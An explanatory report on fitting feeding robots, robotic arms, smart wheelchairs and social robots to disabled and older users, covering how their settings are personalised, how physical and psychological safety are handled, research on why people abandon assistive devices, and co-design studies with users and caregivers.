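# Fitting assistive robots to disabled and older users while keeping them safe

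## What assistive robots do and what it means to fit one to a person

An assistive robot helps a disabled or older person with everyday life by sensing its surroundings and then moving, speaking or both. Roboticists call a robot physically assistive if it helps by moving objects, its user's body or itself, for example by bringing food to the mouth, fetching a dropped phone, helping with dressing or carrying a person about. They call it socially assistive if it helps only through social interaction, such as reminding, encouraging or keeping company. Much of the physical help is with activities of daily living, which are basic self-care tasks such as eating, dressing, washing and moving about. The user is the disabled or older person the robot assists, even if someone else paid for it or set it up. A caregiver is a relative or paid worker who helps the user with daily life.

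The World Health Organization puts the number of people with a significant disability at 1.3 billion. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) starts from that figure and reviews 87 papers, selected from 1,981, that each included some kind of user study with a robot. The research focuses mainly on getting about, eating and picking things up. Far less of it covers dressing, washing and managing medicines, although many people need help with these tasks. Half of the 87 papers had no disabled participants, so much of what engineers know about how these robots suit people comes from people who don't need them.

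### The main kinds of robot

Table-mounted feeders are the simplest physically assistive robots. Obi, made by the American company DESĪN, is a small robotic arm that stands beside a plate with separate compartments. Users control it with accessibility switches, which they can press with any part of the body able to push a button. Tim, whose evaluation at the University of Colorado Denver is described in the university's *A Seat at the Table*, used a switch behind his head to move the spoon between compartments and another by his right arm to bring it to his mouth. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, Osal and colleagues, 2026), a study that DESĪN coordinated, reports that the third generation reaches two inches farther, delivers food faster, and has new modes, including one called "patient power-on".

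An arm on a wheelchair can do more and costs more. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues mounted a Kinova JACO, a six-jointed arm, on a powered wheelchair or a hospital table and gave it a camera and a fork with a force sensor. The user selects a bite in the camera image on a phone or tablet. The arm then skewers the bite, finds the user's face and brings the fork up in a straight line. They put the price at about $50,000, against $8,625 for Obi. Part of the difference is that Obi cannot detect a face, so before the meal a caregiver has to set the spot where the spoon will stop.

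A mobile manipulator is an arm on a base that drives itself around the room. Stretch 4, which Hello Robot released in May 2026 at $29,950, has a telescoping arm and a base that can roll in any direction. According to Hello Robot's *Stretch 4* (2026), people with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) have controlled the robot with a phone in pilots to fetch a drink, close the blinds and feed themselves.

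Powered wheelchairs with collision avoidance look less like robots, but they directly raise the question of who is in control. LUCI, a sensor kit that fits onto an ordinary powered wheelchair, slows or stops the chair when it is about to hit something or roll off an edge, so the chair does not always go where the user points the joystick. Engineers use the term "shared autonomy" when the user and the software both determine the movement.

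Some assistive robots prompt people or keep them company without giving physical help. One example is Paro, a robotic seal that serves as a companion for older people with dementia (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible Personalisation*). For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home about a planned robot. It would find a resident, remind them of a therapy appointment, walk with them to the therapy room and chat on the way.

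### One meal and its settings

Eating is the best example of how much there is to adjust. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) built a robot that feeds a person, offers drinks and wipes their mouth. The research team included two community researchers, who are members of the group the device is meant for. One has a spinal cord injury in the neck and can hardly move their head.

By default, the robot picks up a bite, moves to a waiting position and tells the diner to open their mouth when ready. It measures the position of the head once and brings the fork to a fixed distance outside the mouth. The diner must then lean forward to take the bite. This diner cannot lean forward, so the default leaves the food just out of reach. The other community researcher, who has multiple sclerosis, prefers to lean forward and does well with the same setting.

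For someone who cannot lean forward to take the food, the robot can place it inside the mouth. The software tracks the head continuously, and the arm switches to a controller that yields to pressure. This is the closest physical contact of the meal, and someone who can lean forward would gain nothing from it.

Opening the mouth works poorly as a "ready" signal in company, because people also open their mouths to talk. The diner with the spinal cord injury therefore created a new signal, holding the mouth open for a long time. To create a signal, the user records a few examples of the gesture and a few of other movements, and the software generates a detector that tells them apart. A participant in *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of wearable sensors for timing bites, disliked the open-mouth signal because it made them feel obliged to gape in the middle of a conversation. The same setting can also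 suit a person in one situation and irritate them in another. This participant found a robot that fed at fixed intervals annoyingly slow when eating alone but quite pleasant when talking, since the wait left time to chew.

Some users care more about the company at a meal than about how the robot handles the fork. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) worked with six people who need help at meals, one of whom usually gets only a drink when out with friends. They judge that no earlier system handles both social eating and individual customization across different users and places.

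The right speed for a feeding robot depends on who is eating. Of the people Jenamani and colleagues interviewed, one wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until the last moments before it reached the head. Another has a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, and has to eat slowly, so a speed that is convenient for the first person might make the second choke. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a feeding cycle took about 40 seconds. Participants with motor impairments were on average satisfied with that, but Henry Evans, an expert user, wanted it faster.

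Fitting a robot to a person also means deciding who may change its settings. On the JACO system, the user can change how far from the mouth the fork stops, how fast it moves near the face, where the arm rests between bites, and whether the robot continues by itself or waits for a command. With FEAST, the user types or speaks a request in ordinary language. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns the request into a change of settings, and a separate check compares the change with ranges the makers fixed in advance. Speed during food pick-up can only be low, medium or high, and the wait before the robot continues unprompted must be between 5 and 100. The only steps a user may add to the robot's routine are a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat of the arm. The software rejects any request outside these limits and tells the user that it failed.

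### Customization, adaptation and personalization

Writers on assistive robots often use these three words as synonyms. Andriella and colleagues distinguish them by who starts a change and how it happens.

In customization, the user changes the robot's behavior by an explicit choice, such as picking a voice or a fork distance from a menu. The setting then stays the same until someone changes it. In adaptation, the robot starts the change in response to its surroundings, as when it turns towards whoever is speaking. Adaptation needs no stored information about the individual, and its rules often assume an average user. Personalization, in its narrow sense, also starts with the robot but relies on a user model, which is a lasting record of what the system has inferred about one person's preferences, abilities and habits. For example, a robot might shift its reminders to match an older person's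 daily routine.

They treat the distinctions as regions on a continuum, which seems right. The diner's long open-mouth gesture falls in the middle, since the diner asked for it and supplied the examples, but the software worked out the rule.

The distinction matters because giving users more control tends to require more effort from them. An explicit menu lets users see what they have changed, but using it takes time and confidence that not everyone has. One community researcher on the JACO project liked adjusting the arm's positions, but when the team discussed letting him configure the software's map of obstacles as well, he told them to "totally automate that". A robot that learns by itself saves its user this work but also takes over some decisions, and the ethical risks range from lost privacy to manipulation.

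Most feeding researchers use "personalization" more broadly than Andriella and colleagues do, and the broader sense is more useful for assistive robots. Below, personalization means any change in a robot's behaviour that suits it to one person, whether that person sets it or the robot learns it. Customization is personalization in which a person chooses the settings explicitly.

### Physical and psychological safety

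Zhong and Schmiedel define physical safety as preventing harm from physical contact, and psychological safety as avoiding psychological harm such as stress and discomfort. Engineers have worked much harder on physical safety. On the JACO feeding system, software stops a movement when the measured force passes a threshold, which near the face is 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A separate program checks that the sensors and the emergency stop are working, and the arm halts if half a second passes without that confirmation.

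None of this guarantees that a person will feel safe. The 2019 feeding study used a PR2, a large wheeled robot with arms. Its size intimidated several participants at first, including a woman with motor impairments who remarked that the robot was bigger than she was, though participants reported feeling safe afterwards. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) examines the gap between real and perceived physical safety and proposes adding a criterion based on human perception to the usual physical limits.

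A robot may also seem harmless before anyone has shown that it is. Hello Robot keeps Stretch's weight low so that it is less likely to tip over. Edsinger, speaking for the company, told The Robot Report that the design is fundamentally safer than its rivals, but added that "we wouldn't say it's safety-certified".

The two kinds of safety overlap in frail people, because a sudden fright could put them in physical danger. Residents in the nursing-home study wanted a robot to signal before overtaking them in the corridor, adjust its speed and pass on the left. A manufacturer can measure a robot arm's force in a factory, but can't easily learn whether its approach frightens someone without involving that person.

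### Three claims on the same setting

The user has the clearest claim to control, since they are the one being fed. In their review, Nanavati and colleagues report that users want to be able to stop a robot at any time, and that during feeding they often want to choose the next bite. Users differ on what makes them feel in control. One person interviewed for FEAST said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen took away the feeling of control. Another wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals, to avoid having to specify each one.

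Caregivers have knowledge that the robot lacks, and they have their own worries. In the nursing home, some residents wanted to walk back from therapy without the robot. A caregiver objected that certain residents cannot judge the danger, so "in this case, safety comes first". The groups agreed that a resident may refuse to attend therapy, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. Caregivers also have limited time. The community researcher who used the JACO arm at home expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if setting up the arm took too long, and he thought that reasonable.

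The maker sets limits on use before anyone has met the user. According to the Obi manual from DESĪN, people with dysphagia (difficulty swallowing) should not eat with the device unless an experienced physician or therapist recommends it and considers it safe. The dealer's page, Numotion's *obi the first dining robot of its time*, states more bluntly that diners should be able to chew and swallow without assistance. The ranges in FEAST are similar limits written into software. Engineers call the strictest of these limits hard constraints, which the software may never break to achieve another goal.

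Suppose a user whose swallowing has become unreliable asks a feeding robot for faster bites, because friends are visiting and the slow pace is embarrassing. The user knows how the slow pace feels in company and how much risk a faster one is worth. A caregiver may remember the user's last coughing fit. The maker has tested the arm at its top speed but has never seen this person swallow. Each of them knows something relevant to choosing the one speed the robot will use.

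Nanavati and colleagues found robots that users adjust, robots that adjust themselves, and robots that combine the two, but no guidelines for deciding who should do the adjusting for a given user, task or environment. The answer may differ from one adjustment to another. With a feeding robot, there seems little reason for the manufacturer to decide which vegetable comes next, or for the diner to need to raise the limit on how much force the robot can apply to the face. It is much harder to decide who should set the feeding speed for someone who cannot always swallow reliably.

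## Surveys of why people stop using assistive devices

People often stop using assistive devices that they went to some trouble to get. Researchers call this abandonment, and most of their evidence concerns wheelchairs, canes, braces and hearing aids. One common explanation is that nobody asked the users what they wanted, which would also be a good reason to personalize a robot.

### Phillips and Zhao's survey

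Much of the later literature cites Phillips and Zhao's 1993 survey, *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*. They asked 227 adults with various disabilities how they had selected and acquired their devices, how well the devices performed and whether they still used them. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment was most common in the first year and after five years of use.

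The 29.3% is a share of devices, not people, and it covers devices of every age. Some sources, such as *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements*, give a rate of about 30% "one year after device delivery", which is a different quantity.

Phillips and Zhao found four factors that had a statistically significant relationship with abandonment:

- whoever selected the device had not considered the user's opinion
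- the device was easy to obtain
- the device performed poorly
- the user's needs or priorities had changed

*Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports that changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment. Consulting users before they get a device is sensible, but it can't do much about a need that appears three years later.

The second factor, easy access, is surprising because one would expect it to help people keep using their devices. Perhaps people give less thought to a device they can pick up in an afternoon than to one that takes months of assessment and paperwork. If so, this factor may matter little for an expensive robot arm.

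The timing fits the other factors reasonably well. Users would probably stop using a device within the first year if it never suited them, and a later peak could come from changes in their bodies or from equipment wearing out. But Phillips and Zhao relied on survey responses, which can't establish cause. People who dislike their wheelchairs may also be more likely to remember that nobody asked their opinion.

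### Why the rates are hard to compare

Some published rates are far higher than 29.3%. Petrie and colleagues mention rates of up to 78% for hearing aids. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) presents the same figure as current. Both cite the same book, in editions from 1996 and 2005, so the figure seems to be about thirty years old.

Newer Italian figures for hearing aids are much lower. Federici and Borsci's *The use and non-use of assistive technology in Italy* (2011) describes a pilot in which they telephoned 104 people who had received a device from the public health service at least a year before. A larger survey followed of 749 people with a hearing or mobility device. *How much does abandonment of assistive technology cost Italy's national health service?*, in Atlas of Science, reports that 22.4% of the people with hearing devices had abandoned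 them, compared with 14.4% of those with mobility devices. The most common reason for not using a hearing device was inappropriate design (58%). Health reasons were more common among people who gave up mobility devices.

Comparisons within one survey, like this one, are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, but they still don't produce a stable ranking. Phillips and Zhao found that people abandoned mobility aids more than any other category, while in Italy people kept mobility aids more often than hearing devices. At a rehabilitation center in São Paulo, people gave up walkers, crutches and prostheses (artificial limbs) more often than wheelchairs, which were among the products they kept most.

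The wording of a question can also change the result. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker (1999), in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, asked 53 students whether they had ever used any devices that they no longer used. A student who had replaced an old cane with a better one could truthfully say yes. The students had experience with 134 devices and had abandoned 51, including six wheelchairs. It is unclear whether the 134 include the abandoned ones, so the abandonment rate could be 38% or about 28%. Only 20% of the students contacted took part. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker interviewed them by telephone, which may be why nobody reported abandoning a hearing device.

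| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Zhao | Devices of any age that respondents had completely abandoned | 29.3% |
| Riemer-Reiss and Wacker | Devices that students had once used and no longer did | 28% or 38% |
| Federici and Borsci | People not using a device received at least a year earlier | 25% |
| Atlas of Science (larger Italian survey) | People who had stopped using a device within seven months of getting it | 17.9% |
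| Barak Ventura and colleagues (citing a low-vision clinic) | Magnifiers, filters and similar devices abandoned after three months | 17% |

Only the two Italian surveys measure nearly the same thing, and even they differ in how long people had had their devices. In the larger survey, 40% of the people counted as having stopped using their device had never used it. Their problems arose before any gradual change in their needs could matter.

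### Harmful and reasonable abandonment

When someone stops using a walker because they can walk unaided again, the device has not failed. Abandoning a device is harmful when the person still wants to do the task it helped with but no longer has a way to do it. Few surveys collect enough information to distinguish these cases.

Petrie and colleagues call harmless abandonment "good" abandonment. Their example is the handheld color detector, which many blind people used when choosing clothes until phone apps replaced it. By contrast, Barak Ventura and colleagues define abandonment to include replacing a device with one of a different type, so moving from a color detector to an app would count.

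*Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (Ro, An and colleagues, 2026) uses "abandonment" only when a device does not suit the person or their surroundings, and "discontinuation" when the person no longer needs it. The researchers interviewed ten South Korean adults who had survived a stroke, visiting each at home twice and discussing every device the person had used. The participants had been disabled for 14 years on average.

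All nine people who had used a standing frame had stopped using it, as had all five who had used walkers and eight of the ten who had used manual wheelchairs. People had used these devices mainly in the hospital, so a simple count of how many stopped would be a misleading measure of product quality. For walkers, the only recorded reason for stopping was that the person's walking had improved. One participant had used eating aids in the hospital and then learned to eat with the unaffected hand. If that aid had been a feeding robot, a survey might well have counted it as abandoned.

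The standing frames are harder to classify. Participants mentioned recovery, but also cost and bulk, and one person still needed a frame after leaving the hospital but could not get one. Other devices clearly failed. Four of the six people who had worn an ankle-foot orthosis, a brace that supports the foot and ankle, had stopped. Some had recovered or switched to a cane, but for others the brace stopped fitting because the foot kept changing shape. All three people with shoulder braces gave them up because the weight of the arm hurt their neck and shoulders.

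Ten people's memories of events many years earlier can't support a general rate, and Ro and colleagues don't claim one. Another limitation matters for dividing decisions between users and caregivers. When a caregiver was present, they interviewed the user and caregiver together, settled any disagreement on the spot and recorded one joint answer. The records might not show whether a caregiver had put a wheelchair away against the user's wishes.

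Evidence that people stop because they feel better is also weaker than it may look. *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026) studied 80 people in Spain, 14 of whom had stopped or interrupted their use of a mobility aid. It associates stopping with better perceived health and physical well-being, but a direct comparison of the two groups' questionnaire answers found no significant differences. The association comes largely from correlations among the answers of the 14 who stopped.

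Some people with assistive devices worry that statistics on abandonment can themselves do harm. Insurers often see abandoned devices as wasted money and may refuse to pay for new ones, according to Barak Ventura and colleagues. Vanderheiden, in *Gregg Vanderheiden on Assistive technology (AT) Abandonment*, argues that people overemphasize the problem, partly because abandoned devices stay visible when their owners don't want to throw them out. He welcomes attempts to reduce abandonment but objects to using it as a reason to provide fewer devices. People also stop using ordinary gadgets. In *Diffusion of the Digital Health Self-Tracking Movement in Canada*, 25.5% of 1,014 owners of self-tracking devices had stopped using them, most often because they lost interest.

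### Would personalization keep devices in use?

The argument for personalization is that people abandon devices when nobody considers their opinion, so a robot that does what its user wants will stay in use. The first claim has some support, since Federici and Borsci linked non-use to dissatisfaction with the device and to shortcomings users saw in how the service assigned it. In the larger Italian survey, however, satisfaction with service delivery did not predict abandonment.

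Ro and colleagues summarize a study that followed people home from the hospital and examined their use of grab rails and aids for bathing, toileting and dressing. Having a choice during selection was strongly related to later use, but it did not enter the final statistical model. The predictors in that model were what people thought of the device's characteristics, whether they were anxious and whether they could remember their training. The result gives little reason to think that choice alone keeps a device in use, though choice may still have mattered, for instance by leading people to devices they liked.

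Personalization also differs from consultation more than it seems, because it happens after the user already has the robot. People who have a say in selection can pick a different device or decline one altogether. Adjusting a robot's speed won't help someone who never wanted it in their kitchen.

People also abandon devices made specifically for them. According to a summary on Omnicuris, a medical education site, Swisa and colleagues (2026) studied 27 children and young adults with customized devices and found that 37% had abandoned them. Continued use was associated with satisfaction and a perceived improvement in quality of life. The study did not compare customized devices with standard ones, so customization may still have reduced abandonment.

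*A Retrospective Study of the Use and Abandonment of Assistive Devices* describes older cases of equipment that students designed for particular clients. A wheelchair lift lasted three months because it was heavy and bulky and made the client hard to reach. A mobility device for a child was noisy, gave a rough ride and took a lot of training. A gripper was abandoned after three months because it needed major repairs that no staff had time to do. An aid for art class worked for two years, until its user graduated. A swing-away lap tray was still in use after three and a half years and had needed only minor repairs. Fit to the client mattered in some of these cases, but so did weight, noise and having someone to make repairs.

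The better argument for personalization is that users' needs change. In South Korea's 2020 disability survey, which Ro and colleagues cite, 22.5% of people with brain-related disabilities who had stopped using a device said the main reason was that they had changed physically since getting it. A larger group, 39.9%, said the device did not suit them. Cerebral Palsy Alliance's *Assistive Technology Innovation Survey Report* (2026) also attributes much abandonment to devices that cannot adapt to their users, although it takes this claim from earlier research.

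Some changes in a user's abilities are permanent, such as gradually worsening eyesight, while others come and go, such as a tremor that medication can control or spelling difficulties that increase with tiredness. Petrie and colleagues think easily adjustable technology might accommodate all of these, and they warn against the myth that one assessment of a person's needs is enough. For example, a diner who loses the ability to lean forward could keep using a feeding robot like FEAST by switching to having food placed inside the mouth, an adjustment that a single fitting on delivery day would not allow.

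But adjustable devices have drawbacks. Petrie and colleagues report that people often abandon devices whose settings they have difficulty changing. A robot with forty settings could therefore do worse than one with four. Cerebral Palsy Alliance points out that assistive technology often demands time, patience and skill from caregivers as well as users. If only a busy caregiver knows how to change the settings, a robot may stay badly adjusted for months.

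Support after delivery may be as important as the settings. In *Improving Satisfaction with Assistive Technology Through Better Service Delivery*, Desideri, Magni and colleagues (2026) analyzed an Italian population survey. They found that services before delivery seemed to make users satisfied at first, while services afterwards helped to keep them satisfied. They measured satisfaction and perceived usefulness, but not how long people kept their devices.

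A maker can also change a device so that it no longer suits the user, or discontinue it, even if the user has personalised its settings. One respondent in *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* stopped using a technology because it had become cumbersome and updates had made it less user-friendly for their needs. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, a navigation app for blind people, despite strong support from its users, and companies have also withdrawn feeding robots from sale.

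These surveys support consulting users early and returning regularly to adjust the device, but they don't show that personalization makes people keep it. Showing that would require a trial in which some people get an adjustable robot and others get the same robot with fixed settings, with follow-up well beyond the first year. Similarly, even if co-design, in which users help design the device, improves a product, that doesn't show that people keep it.

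### What is known about robots

The evidence on robots themselves is thin. The most useful figures would show how many people still use a wheelchair-mounted arm, an exoskeleton (a powered frame worn on the body) or a companion robot after one year and after five, but good ones are hard to find. Much of the closest available evidence comes from rehabilitation clinics.

*Factors Influencing Adoption and Sustained Use of Rehabilitation Technologies*, a review by Olsen, Lim and colleagues of research on equipment used in therapy, describes poor uptake and many abandoned devices. For *Use of Technology in the Rehabilitation Setting*, three clinicians spent 44 hours watching therapists in ten rehabilitation units and saw them use only 42% of the 90 kinds of device available. The 42% figure is weak evidence of whether a person would keep a robot at home, because therapists may use the other devices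 at other times and usually choose the equipment in a clinic themselves.

Patients who have tried rehabilitation robots seem to like them. *Identifying needs in adult rehabilitation to support the clinical implementation of robotics* surveyed 424 Italian patients, who had limited experience of robots but rated it positively. Using a robot during a course of therapy is much easier than charging, cleaning and repairing one for five years, so these ratings may not predict long-term use.

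Software can record when someone uses a robot, which gives robots an advantage for this research. Petrie and colleagues argue that surveys and interviews after the event are not enough. They built a phone app that asks people with mobility aids, up to seven times a day, what they are doing, whether they are using the aid and whether it is causing problems. A robot could log much of this without interrupting anyone, although the log would not show why someone stopped using the robot.

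*Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* comes closer to this approach. People with severe motor disabilities could operate equipment at home with their eyes, and the system recorded each activation. The researchers did not share these records with the participants, to avoid making them feel obliged to use the system. One possible reason for non-use was that the technology drew attention to the person's disability. In earlier work that the paper cites, non-acceptance by the patient accounted for 30.3% of the reasons for abandoning or not using a device. Unwanted attention could be a serious problem for feeding robots, because a robot arm at a restaurant table is far more conspicuous than a hearing aid. The user should decide whether to put up with the attention, even if a caregiver would find the robot convenient.

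### Safety features that interrupt too often

A robot that stops whenever it detects a possible danger may be safe but too annoying to use. A feeding arm's force limit could interrupt a meal, and collision avoidance could brake a wheelchair at a doorway its user knows how to get through. If this happens several times a day, the user might switch the feature off or go back to asking a caregiver for help.

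This is plausible, but the surveys above don't test it. "Poor device performance" in Phillips and Zhao's survey could mean unnecessary stops or a broken wheel, and most of the devices in these surveys had no software that could stop them.

However, removing safety stops to please users could backfire if the robot then frightens them. In the Spanish study by Jiménez Arberas and colleagues, people who felt safe using a mobility aid also tended to say that it benefited them, with a correlation of 0.82. Feeling safe might make an aid more useful, or people might feel safer with an aid they already like, but the risk exists either way.

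To find out whether frequent safety stops lead people to give up assistive robots, a study would need to record each stop, judge whether there was a real danger, and check who was still using the robot a year later. It would also help to know whether people who quit had asked for a change to the safety settings, and who had refused it. Without this evidence, a manufacturer can't assume that frequent stops are harmless, and a user's complaint about them is worth investigating before anyone decides the user is being careless.

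## Interviews and co-design with users and caregivers

A survey of abandoned devices covers only devices that people already have. To learn what people would accept from a robot that is not yet on sale, researchers have to ask them, usually in interviews and workshops with a few dozen participants at most.

### How researchers ask about future robots

Most people have never seen an assistive robot, so they give vague answers when simply asked about one. Researchers can address this with speculative videos, which show an imagined robot at work. In a study of feeding robots that Kashyap and colleagues summarize, disabled participants watched videos of a robot feeding someone in social settings, such as a meal with friends. They then said in interviews what they would want changed, and the researchers condensed the answers into nine design principles. This method doesn't require a working robot,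 but people mostly react to what the video shows, so they may never mention a task that it leaves out.

Design workshops let participants invent more. To study social meals, Kashyap and colleagues held individual sessions of 75 to 90 minutes with six disabled people. A facilitator explained robot-assisted feeding and showed a picture of a robot arm. Each participant then described a restaurant scene aloud, and an image generator drew it in under a minute, so they didn't have to sketch it by hand. Next, they made an avatar of themselves and a six-panel storyboard of an occasion such as a business meal. Finally, they went through nine moments in detail, such as waiting for food or sharing a dish. At each moment, the facilitator asked what the robot was doing and how it could behave better.

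The researchers analyzed what participants said and ignored the pictures, because the image generator sometimes added things nobody had asked for or misrepresented their abilities. Participants became less willing to correct its mistakes as they tired later in the session.

In both kinds of study, researchers still choose the questions and write the paper. In community-based participatory research, disabled people share this work from the first idea to publication. In *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024) describe working this way with two community researchers on the University of Washington's feeding robot. The community researchers put the team in touch with participants and helped run a study, and one of them co-authored a paper. In return, the team automated a mailing list for one community researcher and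 helped him find resources for an appeal against his health insurer.

*Disability Rights and Robotics* (Savage and Curran, 2023) describes a larger British group of 25 co-researchers, including disabled college students, adults with experience of disability or of caring for a relative, robotics students, academics and a cartoonist. Before anyone encountered a robot, the members discussed what rights meant in their everyday lives and what would make the project ethical. They named standard ethics requirements, such as informed consent, but also the pace of the work and people's feelings. At the first laboratory session, they wrote their questions on the tablecloths. The college students asked whether a robot would understand someone who speaks through software, and social work students raised the right to refuse a robot.

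The group had planned three laboratory sessions but held only one before the COVID-19 lockdown. The project then moved online, and members who could not get online had to drop out.

### Why half the studies include no disabled people

Half of the 87 papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed had no disabled participants, and these papers mostly tested designs late in development. Nearly all the formative studies, which shape an early design, included disabled people, but only 14 papers contained one. Most summative studies, which evaluate a nearly finished system, tested it only on people without disabilities. Some called these tests preliminary, implying that tests with disabled participants would follow, but the review found few that did. The review may slightly undercount disabled people's involvement, since papers don't always mention that a co-author is disabled.

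Testing late-stage designs on people unlike the intended users is a problem for safety as well as comfort. A tester who can turn away from a feeding robot's fork learns little about what it is like to be unable to.

According to Nanavati and colleagues, disabled people are harder to recruit for studies because they tend to have less access to technology. Universities often recruit their own students, but barriers to higher education keep many disabled people from enrolling. A trip to a laboratory can mean booking a caregiver and a vehicle and rescheduling the day's meals and medicines. All of this takes longer than many research schedules allow.

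Some teams have found ways around these obstacles. In one of the projects that Nanavati and colleagues describe, ten people with motor impairments remotely operated a Stretch robot in a kitchen, so they did not have to travel. Another team rented a booth at REHACARE, a large rehabilitation trade fair, and ran individual sessions with 24 people in four days. The researchers had to cope with noise, stray light and unreliable wireless connections, and whenever the robot broke down, they lost participants they could not reschedule.

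### Tasks people would give a robot

Sørensen, Johannesen and colleagues, in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, introduced nine Norwegian wheelchair users to EVE, a wheeled humanoid robot 186 centimeters tall, in a hospital apartment where patients practice living independently. EVE first did some chores, such as picking up a towel and pouring potato chips into a bowl. It then brought each participant water in the way they had asked for. One wanted a wineglass because they could grip the stem. Another drank through a straw from a bottle the robot held. Finally, each participant chose a task. About a week later, an interviewer played back the video and asked what they had thought.

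All nine participants wanted help with tidying, fetching things and picking up what they had dropped. Those who received personal care said a robot could never completely replace their human carers, and that it could not manage things like catheters and breathing masks. One man was willing to try the robot at home but did not want its help in the bathroom. A woman said she could have used it the year before, but her breathing had since worsened and she could now be without a person for only very short periods.

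Some users wanted a robot partly to get a rest from people. One participant felt as if she were at work when her assistants were in the house, because she thought she had to be pleasant to them, and she expected to relax more easily with a robot. Nanavati and colleagues describe another project in which people interviewed at home also wanted time alone without a caregiver. Caregivers might welcome the same robot because it saves them work, but the two aims can lead to different designs. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that developers often put caregivers' needs first and treat the user's autonomy as a problem to solve.

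The six participants in the social dining study wanted help with more than eating. They imagined a robot that could pass dishes, take a bank card out of a wallet or lift a glass for a toast. They expected it to join in a toast only when told to, because they saw it as an extension of their own body. They also wanted several ways to control it. One participant would press buttons on a good day but might need more help when tired or when her hand was sore. Another suggested red, yellow and green lights to show what the robot was about to do.

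Participants wanted the robot to learn their preferences, such as how small to cut the food, but not to learn about their disabilities. The two are hard to separate, since a robot that learns to cut food small enough for someone to swallow has also learned something about how they swallow. Kashyap and colleagues recommend that robots respond to what users tell them and to visible symptoms, without inferring a diagnosis. That seems workable at a restaurant table, but a robot that places food inside the mouth would need more information.

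### Learning from caregivers

Some of this knowledge comes most easily from caregivers. *SPARCS* (Madan, Jenamani and colleagues, 2022) describes a man it calls Morgan, whose stroke at 40 left him unable to speak or move his arms and legs. When he wants a bite, he turns to his caregiver. The caregiver has to put solid food near his lower left molar, because his tongue cannot move it there, and presses down on his tongue to keep him from gagging. The right method also depends on who is helping. Morgan is tall, so his partner, who is short, has to dress him differently from his tall professional caregiver.

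SPARCS is a framework for turning such details into a plan that a robot can follow. It has five steps:

1. Researchers describe the user, the caregiver and the home.
2. Caregivers, users and occupational therapists set out the tasks that a human helper performs. They start with human care because most of them have never worked with a robot.
3. Researchers add a description of the robot.
4. Roboticists propose a version of the tasks for the robot, and the people who know about caregiving correct it.
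5. Engineers write the software for each movement.

Larger tasks contain smaller ones that the robot can reuse, so lifting a leg can be part of both dressing and a sponge bath.

Madan and colleagues collected data on six care recipients and tested how useful one part of it was. For a woman they call Natalia, they compared a feeding program that used measurements of how far she could move her neck with one that assumed full mobility. The program with her measurements always found a workable path for the fork and required the least neck movement of the methods they compared. This is good evidence for measuring people's bodies, but it has less to do with their wishes. A plan based on how caregivers work now could preserve habits that the user never liked. Morgan, for instance, wants to do some care activities himself, partly to give his partner a rest.

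### Where users and caregivers disagree

Zhong and Schmiedel put the same questions to five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders at a nursing home in Switzerland. Interviewers asked open questions about each of the six tasks planned for the therapy-escort robot. Participants then chose the three values that mattered most for each task from 14 cards with labels such as "privacy" and "safety".

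People mentioned competence most often, and safety much more often than autonomy. These counts are a poor guide to importance, because autonomy came up mainly when people discussed a resident refusing therapy, while safety was relevant the whole way down the corridor.

Caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to notify them about problems, including when a resident felt unwell or refused therapy. They also hoped it would carry reports between nurses and therapists. Residents expected it to keep what they told it confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition, which the resident may want to keep private. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot ask for the resident's consent before sharing such information.

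They also suggest that if a resident insists on walking back from therapy alone, the robot should accept the decision and then notify staff, who can intervene. But if a nurse appears every time, the resident isn't walking alone, even though the robot accepted their choice. It would be fairer if the resident knew about the notification before deciding. Staff have a practical reason to want the notification, because searching for a missing resident takes time away from everyone else.

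Caregivers and medical staff can also disagree with each other. Zhong and Schmiedel summarize a study by Kim and colleagues in which both groups considered a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff thought the robot should stop filming if the person asked, while caregivers saw the observation as necessary for their work. In response, Kim and colleagues designed software that analyzes the movement of a person's joints without storing camera data, though it still requires a camera in the bathroom.

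*What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs* (Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) reports tensions between healthcare workers and disabled people in two co-design projects, one with people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and the other with people with cancer. Constant observation is a typical source of conflict because it can help a health worker follow a patient's condition but take away the patient's privacy.

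**Privacy at home.** Seven of the nine Norwegians had no privacy concerns about EVE, perhaps because they were used to having other people in their homes. The other two objected to a remote operator looking in without telling them. Participants suggested a warning light or sound and a log that users could check, all of which would be cheap to provide. In the nursing home, one resident thought it was enough for the robot to knock before coming in, while another wanted it to ask permission, so this could be a personal setting. Relatives also have privacy to protect, and all three in the study disliked the idea of the robot knowing about the family.

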